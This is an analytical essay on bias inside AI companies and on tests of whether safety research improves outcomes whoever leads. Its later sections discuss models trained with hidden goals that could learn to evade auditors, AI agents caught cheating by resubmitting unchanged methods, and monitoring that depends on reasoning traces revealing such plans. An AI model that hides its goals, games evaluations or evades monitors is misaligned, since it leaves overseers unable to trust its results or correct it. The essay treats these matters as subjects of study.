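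Employees who think their company is going too fast may still work on a risky model because they expect to be replaced if they refuse. If 200 engineers reason this way, the project goes ahead, although together they could have stopped it. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* uses this collective action problem to explain how a company could take a risk that nearly all its staff oppose. It adds that refusing still sets the company back, because finding a replacement takes time and the replacement will probably be less skilled. Gao confirmed that people at OpenAI justify their work by saying that someone else would do it. He doubted the post's suggestion that companies also hide the danger by splitting the relevant facts between teams, because in his experience knowing those facts seldom decided whether a person worried.

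### Why outsiders can't easily correct insiders

Good outside criticism could correct some of these errors, but critics need information that companies control. One former employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff at OpenAI checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. When researchers avoid a project, people inside the company do not learn what it would have found either.

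The problem extends beyond catastrophic risk. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that at least two members of OpenAI's economics team left partly because the company had become reluctant to publish unfavourable findings. After one of them left, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was responsible for putting AI into the world. That aim is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge the solutions without knowing what the research found.

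Staff leaving OpenAI had a financial reason to keep quiet. A report quoted in a thread by William S said that they could lose vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign an exit agreement or broke it. OpenAI dropped the threat after the press exposed it in May 2024. Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين* reports that the company promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it.

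In November 2026 OpenAI went further and let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models from within the company, as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They get access to unreleased models and internal data, but a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

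The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo might therefore correct mistaken beliefs about the models, but it will find it harder to correct those about the company, because much of that evidence is in what staff say to each other.

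### Has anyone measured the distortion?

Gao thought the distortion showed up in predictions, and wrote that typical staff at AI companies often expect less progress in capabilities and fewer alarming alignment failures than actually occur. If he is right, they will also tend to overestimate how much time is left for safety work. A reader replied that many other people make the same mistake about capabilities. A fair test would have to record forecasts in advance and compare those of staff with those of outsiders who have similar technical knowledge. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

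A survey on this question would need many people. After running a survey on a different subject, leogao calculated that he would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. He decided to trust anecdotes less, and his impression of his own colleagues is an anecdote. By the same kind of calculation, about 55 people in each group would be enough to detect a larger difference, such as 50% versus 75%.

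In 2026, staff at frontier developers signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Jasmine Wang, who was then at OpenAI, said she and 1,385 others had signed, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier developers' staff. So working at a developer doesn't stop people from wanting the industry to slow down. But the petition is little evidence of whether they accept the argument for speeding up a favoured developer, because a person can want the government to slow everyone and still want their own employer to lead until it does.

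The silence of the other 90% is also hard to interpret, since some of them may fear for their jobs. OpenAI later dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. The three believe they were dismissed for their safety advocacy, which OpenAI denies. Not long before, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Whoever is right, other staff may now say less.

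The nearest well-studied parallel comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the research network Cochrane, drew on 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies with industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). At that ratio, if 60% of independent studies favoured a treatment, about 80% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reported favourable results on how well the treatment worked 1.27 times as often. Standard quality checks did not explain the difference, because sponsored studies did about as well on most of them and better on blinding. An AI company's safety papers could therefore be too favourable as a whole even if a reader found nothing wrong with any single one.

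We can't apply the 1.34 figure to AI companies, though. A drug maker nearly always wants its drug to look good, whereas an AI company may gain from a frightening result that makes its model look powerful or its rivals look careless. The reviewers could also compare sponsored studies with independent ones, but there are hardly any independent studies of unreleased AI models. Most importantly, the review measured studies' conclusions, which depend on how sponsors design the studies and which ones they publish. It didn't measure the scientists' private beliefs, which are the closer parallel to an engineer's belief that her company should win.

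### How independent is the rest of the field?

Distorted judgement inside companies matters more if most AI safety researchers work there, and two estimates suggest they do. *Have we already lost?* estimates that most of the field's talent now works at Anthropic. The post does not treat this as clearly bad in itself, but says it would be if Anthropic were wrong about key questions or if money and status biased its thinking. A Lightcone staff member separately estimated that over half the field's talent works at frontier developers in general.

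Both estimates weight people by skill, so they depend heavily on whom the estimator admires. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers work at developers. If each of them counts as much as three researchers elsewhere, developers have 56% of the talent.

One commenter on *Have we already lost?* called it an exaggeration to say that the safety field barely exists outside Anthropic, since there are many other safety organisations. Another thought the claim was false for governance, forecasting and public opinion, but quite plausible for technical work. Technical researchers outside the companies often lack access to the newest models, and if they find something, they may later learn that a company had already found it and not published it.

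Many independent groups still depend on people with ties to developers. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. A critic who looked briefly at four funders found financial conflicts of interest at three, including Open Philanthropy. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers. These ties can also help outsiders do their work. According to one account in thezvi, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had been central to METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

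The Lightcone staff member worried that the companies' incentives now shape the whole field's sense of how hard alignment is. He suggested that the world might be better off if several existing fields studied the problem on their own terms, even with worse tools, because companies would find it harder to sway them all.

Outsiders have biases too, as Gao agreed. He thought LessWrong's ran in roughly the opposite direction to the companies', and advised people to spend time in both places and correct for both. A reader objected that anyone can look moderate by choosing which two extremes to stand between. Gao then clarified that he thought LessWrong was much closer to the truth. But a paper quoted by Transformer warns that researchers who worry about AI may read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour, partly because a small, tight-knit group writes most of the papers. An outsider who has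 built a career on predicting disaster would also find it as awkward as any employee to change their mind.

### The case for company safety teams

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, defended such teams when Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. He thought they probably do more than anyone else to determine which technical safeguards AI systems end up with. A model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages and following instructions. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at meeting any of these, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Shah said his team mostly knows what to do, and that the hard part is getting it into the product.

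On this account, much of the work of making a real system safer consists of the small changes to large projects that Gao listed as a distortion. Outside ideas matter too, and Shah's example was Redwood's work on AI control, which tests whether safeguards hold even if a model is trying to get round them. He expected DeepMind to rely on arguments based on AI control to show that Gemini is safe, but somebody inside the company still has to build the safeguards.

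Shah runs one of these teams, so his position could bias him in the ways that Gao describes. Outsiders can test part of what he said by checking which safeguards in released models came from safety teams and whether product teams would have added them anyway. Other insiders have found their influence more limited. David Robinson worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and left in 2026 after more than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but found this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. Both men could be right, since a safety team may be able to add a safeguard to a model but not change how quickly the company builds the next one.

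Shah's argument supports the workplace claim, that some safety research goes better inside a company, but it also gives a reason to doubt the speed claim. Suppose a safety team can work on three changes at a time and each takes four months to get into the product, so the team finishes nine a year. If the company is three years from building dangerous AI, the team can finish 27 changes first. If faster engineering cuts that to two years, the team can finish only 18, unless the company also speeds up safety changes.

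## How can researchers test whether their work helps safety whoever wins?

A safety team that adds safeguards to its company's models helps the world only if that company leads or its rivals copy the safeguards. Researchers rarely know who will lead, so they need ways to check whether their work would improve safety whoever wins.

Seven tests can help. The speed test builds on a method from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The test of exit conditions combines one of Ngo's proposals in *What just happened?* with advice from a LessWrong user, and the test of outside criticism extends Nick Joseph's advice to job applicants. The other four are new here, though medical researchers have long recorded predictions in advance. Harmful work could pass any one of the seven, so they are most useful together.

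### Would it still help if a rival led?

A researcher can list the developers that might lead when AI becomes dangerous and estimate how much her work would lower the risk if each one led. The table gives invented estimates for three projects, in percentage points taken off the risk of catastrophe.

| Project | Anthropic leads (30%) | OpenAI leads (40%) | Another company leads (30%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
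| A test for dangerous behaviour that any company can run | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| A safety tool that works only inside Anthropic's training system | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A cheaper way to train models, which rivals copy | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.15 |

The test for dangerous behaviour helps safety whoever leads, so it passes. The safety tool's value depends heavily on Anthropic leading. The tool may still be worth pursuing, but its average value would fall from 0.60 to 0.20 if Anthropic's chance of leading fell to 10%. The cheaper training method fails because it does harm whenever a rival leads.

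This procedure deliberately ignores any change in who leads, which is the main benefit that defenders of the speed claim expect. An engineer whose work fails the test can still defend it, but she has to show that her company's extra chance of winning outweighs the lost time. The estimates can also mislead if she assumes that every rival would use her work, because a company that leads because it skips safety tests will probably skip hers too.

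### Can rivals, regulators and outside researchers use it?

To test whether her work transfers, a researcher can list what a rival, a regulator and an independent scientist would each need to use it, such as code, a model's weights or thousands of chips. A year later, she checks what they have done with it. If the work is a safety test, for example, it passes when a rival has run it on its own model and changed something because of the outcome, or when a regulator has written it into a rule. Work fails if nobody can use it without her company's private software. Citations are weaker evidence, because people often cite methods they never use.

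Methods that make AI more capable also spread between developers, as RLHF did from OpenAI to DeepMind and Anthropic. So researchers should count only the spread of the safety benefit as a pass, and count any acceleration of AI capabilities that spreads with it as a harm. Rivals may also copy the general form of a practice but leave out the demanding parts, as they did with responsible scaling policies.

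### How much does it speed AI up?

For the speed test, the researcher estimates how many days her work takes off the next training run or product launch, both at her own company and at any rival that copies the work. If each month of speed-up adds 0.005 to the total risk, an illustrative figure, ten days would add about 0.0016. Her work passes if its safety benefit is clearly larger than the risk it adds.

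If a researcher's work changes how a model is trained, she can also train two copies of the model, one with the change and one without, and compare their scores on safety and capability tests. If only the safety scores improve, the result is easy to interpret. If both improve, the safety scores may have risen just because the model became more capable.

Ren and colleagues developed a way to find out which safety scores tend to rise with capability. It has four steps.

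1. Collect many models' scores on standard capability benchmarks, such as maths problems and exam questions. The researchers used 12 of these benchmarks and 26 chat models.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models. This sum is a model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
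4. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measure how well the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If n models have no tied ranks, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8, or 80%. The table gives some results from *Safetywashing*. A higher score on each benchmark means a safer model.

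| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider moral | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people of different groups alike | 33.2% |
| TAP | Refusing harmful requests that another AI has disguised | −42.8% |
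| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A company could therefore raise its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety progress, which the researchers call safetywashing. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, and that verbal arguments were not a reliable way to tell which ones.

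A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere, even if the property is important. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

The method also can't judge a single project, because it compares benchmarks across different models. For example, across language models, the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. But the score may still show which of two ways of making the same model's confidence more realistic works better.

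A rough correction can connect the method to the two-copy experiment. Let S be the rise in the safety score, C the rise in the capability score, and β the rise in safety that usually comes with one unit of capability across other models. The improvement that capability doesn't explain is:

S − βC

If safety rises by 8 points, capability rises by 2 units and β is 3, the correction subtracts 6 points and leaves a safety gain of 2. It assumes that this training change affects the two scores in the usual proportion, which may be wrong. The 2 units of extra capability are still a drawback, however large the safety gain is.

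### What later studies found

The models tested in *Safetywashing* are now old, but newer studies also give little reason to expect more capable models to be safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early signs on several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more.

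Some of these correlations may be unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on a test of recognising unsafe behaviour and a test of refusing harmful tasks. The scores seemed to trade off across seven models (ρ = −0.64), but the correlation disappeared across 18 (ρ = +0.02). A quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 gave correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A researcher who tests her method on a handful of models could easily find a correlation that would disappear if she tested more.

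The choice of score also matters. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main measure, F1, gives no direct credit for correctly labelling a record safe. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). Here π was 0.527, so that program would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

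The word "safety" covers several different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used results from 134 models and found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. One bias benchmark tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other measures of bias, yet it is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model. A researcher should therefore say which kind of harm her work reduces and check this with more than one benchmark.

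### Predictions recorded in advance

A researcher can guard against hindsight bias by writing down, before she starts, what effect she expects her work to have and what she thinks would happen without it. Each prediction needs a probability, a date and a way to settle it. Someone with no stake in the work can keep a dated copy and score the predictions later.

Researchers can also use the Brier score to check their predictions. For a single yes-or-no prediction it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the engineer gives an 80% chance that a rival will use her safety test within a year, and a 10% chance that a rival will copy her training method. If nobody uses the test and a rival copies the method, she scores 0.64 on the first prediction and 0.81 on the second. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for both would have scored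 0.25 each time. One bad result could be bad luck, but if this keeps happening, she is too optimistic about her work. She passes if, over many predictions, she scores at least as well as an informed outsider and errs about equally towards optimism and pessimism.

The test's weak point is the counterfactual, because nobody can score a researcher's prediction about what would have happened without her work. She can instead predict something observable that bears on it, such as whether another group will publish a similar method before she does. She could also pass the test by making only easy predictions, so the person who scores them should choose some of the questions.

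The independent copy matters. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage of their study, but nobody outside the team had dated the notes, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They sensibly described all their analyses as exploratory.

### Treating harms and benefits equally

A researcher can test her work by judging its harms and benefits against the same counterfactual and by the same standard of proof. The work passes if its benefits outweigh its harms both relative to her company's schedule and relative to what the whole field would have done. It fails if it looks good only when she measures the benefits against one baseline and the harms against the other.

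She should also ask someone who doubts the work to list its harms, or at least list them herself before she lists the benefits, because listing weaknesses reduced bias in the bargaining experiments.

The test can mislead through false balance, in which she sets a well-documented harm against a speculative benefit and treats them as equally certain.

### Exit conditions and real alternatives

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes that people who make complicated decisions state the beliefs those decisions depend on, and later either admit that events have disproved those beliefs or say publicly that their reasons have changed. He prefers individuals to do this, because nobody in particular is accountable for a group statement.

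An exit condition turns such a belief into a plan. The engineer might write that she will leave the training team if her company holds a three-month lead for half a year without delaying anything for safety. She passes if the condition could plausibly be met soon and someone else knows about it. A promise to leave once the company becomes reckless is too vague, because she can always decide that it isn't reckless yet.

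A researcher who sets a condition for leaving her job also needs somewhere to go. In the discussion of Thomas's job, a LessWrong user advised people to have at least three good plans they really believe in, including at least one very different from what they are doing now. The user had found that this rule helped against inertia and motivated reasoning. Thomas said he had thought a fair bit about alternatives when he accepted the job but had explored them much less since, and he suspected that he didn't quite meet this standard.

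The rule is easy to satisfy on paper, but a plan to "do policy work" hardly counts unless she has spoken to people who might hire her and knows whether she could live on the salary. She may also keep changing her conditions, as Anthropic has changed its commitments. Dated copies of the conditions will show these changes but won't prevent them.

### Criticism from people who know enough

Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its training work, wanted applicants to ask capabilities staff how their work leads to a better outcome, and to ask themselves whether the company would actually follow that plan over the next five years. The second question matters because even a plausible plan does no good if the company stops following it.

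A researcher can question her own work in a similar way by giving her theory of impact to two or three people who are likely to disagree, with enough information to find its weak links, and asking what evidence would change their minds. She passes if they can explain her case accurately and she has either answered their strongest objection or changed the project because of it. If company secrecy keeps her from telling them what they need to know, she hasn't passed yet.

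A critic from the safety team knows the technical details but is prone to the distortions on Gao's list, while an outside critic may know too little and have other biases. Asking one of each is therefore better than asking two of the same kind.

### A method for finding hidden goals

For example, researchers could train a model to pursue a secret goal, then publish a procedure that helps auditors who don't know the goal find it. The procedure would still be useful if a different developer took the lead, because any leader could use it. It would transfer best if it didn't require the model's weights, since independent scientists can't get the weights of most frontier models. It wouldn't make any model more capable, though it could make companies confident enough to launch some models sooner.

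That confidence could also do harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method finds 80% of such goals and wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 2.3%. But a company that trains its models until they pass might teach them to avoid detection. If the method then found only 20% of hidden goals, a clean result would leave the chance at about 8.6%, while managers still believed it was 2.3%.

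The researchers could predict how often auditors from another company will find planted goals, and invite sceptics to build models designed to evade the auditors. To treat benefits and harms equally, they would need to count false confidence as a harm, just as they count every goal found as a benefit. A sensible exit condition would be to stop recommending the method once models can reliably evade it.

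### Coding agents that finish long tasks

Suppose a company changes its training so that coding agents make fewer mistakes. If any mistake causes a 100-step task to fail, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 37% of the time, and one that is 99.5% reliable succeeds 61% of the time. The team might call this safety work because an agent that makes fewer mistakes deletes fewer files by accident.

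This project fails the speed test. The same agents help engineers build the next model, so a large rise in reliability could bring dangerous AI closer. If a rival leads and copies the change, the rival speeds up too. More reliable agents are also better at completing harmful tasks. The total number of accidents could even rise. If accidents per task halve but customers run four times as many tasks, the total doubles.

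To claim a separate safety benefit, the team would have to show that agents trained with the change exceed their instructions less often than equally capable agents trained without it. The team could predict the size of the reduction beforehand and promise to stop calling the project safety work if it doesn't appear. An outside critic should ask whether the company would have made the change anyway to please its customers. If so, the team is responsible for little of either the harm or the benefit. If the team can't show a separate safety benefit, the project is capabilities work, and the team needs the speed claim to justify it.

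### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) is about how alignment research could keep up with rapidly improving models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that try to fix problems such as deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on one problem at a time. Each agent reads earlier research, proposes a training method and uses it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then sees the score and tries again, for up to 48 hours in total.

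A method's score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes, so raising a model from 40% to 70% closes half of the 60-point gap. The researchers combine several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero unless it improves the model on every one. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

The work would still be fairly useful if Google, Meta or Microsoft led, because the agents improved models from all three, among others. Anthropic has also released the software that runs the agents, and anyone can adapt it. Whether rivals use it will be better evidence of how well the work transfers, but a few months is too short a time to judge.

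The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained. In an early trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full training, used for the released model, closed 72%. Anthropic says the winning solution was about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the trial measured only the ten problems the agents were trying to fix, so it doesn't show that the agents could replace the rest of the company's alignment training.

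The speed test gives the least reassuring result. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, but did not check whether any method improved those abilities. The agents' training methods may add little capability, and a two-copy comparison could measure how much. The bigger risk is that someone could have the agents improve scores on capability benchmarks instead of safety benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

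In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects more generally that making models better at alignment research also makes them better at capabilities research. He can easily imagine such a programme inventing reasoning models if it had started a few years earlier. But the August study used existing Claude models and did not train them to be better researchers, so his objection applies more to what companies might do next.

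The agents pass a small version of the prediction test. Before training a model, each has to describe its method in a short paper, which the software freezes so that the agent can't change its explanation after seeing the result. To test whether the whole project will make AI safer, its researchers would have to record a broader prediction, such as how many other developers will use the software within a year.

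One of Anthropic's comparisons treats the agents more favourably than the humans. The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reported the best of over 150 attempts from each run of the agents, while the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't direct and suggests that humans could refine the agents' methods.

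An exit condition could depend on how much cheating by AI agents goes undetected. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Anthropic could test its monitors on planted examples of cheating and stop relying on the agents if the monitors missed more than, say, one in twenty.

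The project has also had informed criticism. Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could contain serious errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. A company would then be wrongly confident that it had aligned its next model. Chen and colleagues thank Bowkis for his feedback, and the title of their paper limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that limit.

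Overall, the project seems likely to help the leading developer, whoever that is, deal with failures that people already know how to measure. But its effect on speed, which nobody has measured, could outweigh that benefit.

### When safety work also improves the product

One could object that the speed test penalises the safety methods that companies are most likely to use. Suppose a method lowers every developer's risk by 0.5 percentage points but also improves products, which brings dangerous AI two weeks closer. At the illustrative rate, those two weeks add about 0.23 points of risk, so the method still lowers total risk by about 0.27 points. A method that doesn't speed anything up might lower a developer's risk by a full point, but if the only company that uses it has a 10% chance of leading, total risk falls by just 0.1 points.

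This objection is right that researchers shouldn't reject a method merely because it helps the product, but they still need to estimate whether the figure is really two weeks. If it were two months, the popular method would do more harm than good.

Ngo worries that people keep making this argument until almost any capabilities work counts as safety work. One of his current examples is scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't check themselves. He expects most of this research to work well enough to produce valuable training data for today's models, but not well enough to reliably oversee much more capable ones. The findings of Ren and colleagues fit his concern, since two datasets used to study scalable oversight had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with capability. These correlations describe the datasets, so they don't prove that the oversight methods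 fail. A more direct test would check whether a method still catches a model's mistakes when the model is far more capable than its overseers.

The label "safety research" can hide the problem. Ren and colleagues describe how work often counts as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher did it. Companies that want good publicity and scientists who want grants also have reasons to use the label.

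### Secret work and gaming

Some valuable work has to stay private. A company that published every detail of how it protects its models' weights would help thieves, so good security work can fail the transfer test. The security team can still share general practices with other companies and let a government agency or hired hackers look for weaknesses. Protecting the weights also has some value when a rival leads, because a stolen copy of the second-best model could still do great harm.

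Other groups withhold research to avoid speeding up AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, decided to keep its research private by default for this reason. If a group withholds an idea that could make AI more capable, it is good that the idea doesn't spread.

People can also game the tests. The engineer can choose generous probabilities, friendly critics and easy predictions, or redo her estimates until she gets a good result, much as Claude resubmitted unchanged methods. People also tend to stop following even good rules for using a test. Ren and colleagues found that one bias benchmark included a set of questions only for comparison, yet companies such as Google DeepMind reported their results on it as a safety score.

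Fixing the procedure in advance and letting someone else choose the benchmarks and critics would help. We should also learn more from a fail than from a pass. Suppose half of all projects are good, 90% of good projects pass, and gaming lets 60% of bad ones pass too. A pass then raises the chance that a project is good from 50% to only 60%, but a fail lowers it to 20%.

### The norms Ngo proposes

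Ngo would probably distrust several of these tests, because they rely on counterfactuals. At the end of *What just happened?*, he compares arguments about speeding up the right things to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. Both depend on predicting the actions of other people who are making similar decisions. He prefers strategies that don't require such predictions.

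Ngo's main proposal is that people should decide as if they were choosing for many others as well, because others may copy them and because people in similar positions tend to reason alike. This raises a serious objection to the speed claim. If engineers at three companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, and each group speeds its company up by a month, nobody's lead changes and dangerous AI arrives a month sooner. Ngo accepts that the rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual situations, and he recommends that those people state the beliefs their decision depends on.

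He also thinks that improving the world sometimes requires people to move away from money, prestige or power. A commenter replied that few people can keep this up, because nobody gets credit for harmful things they chose not to do. The commenter's research group had discussed ways to get more out of language models at a retreat in early 2023, such as giving them space to write down their thinking. To avoid advancing capabilities, the group published none of this, and it later had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He thought people under such pressure usually come to believe that the rewarding choice is also the right one.

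Another commenter said he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but would rather not die. Ngo answered that he was mainly trying to improve the conduct of a few leaders, because others would then find it easier to follow. Funders could also help by rewarding restraint. A research group could give someone trustworthy a dated description of an idea it had held back, then ask for credit once others had published it.
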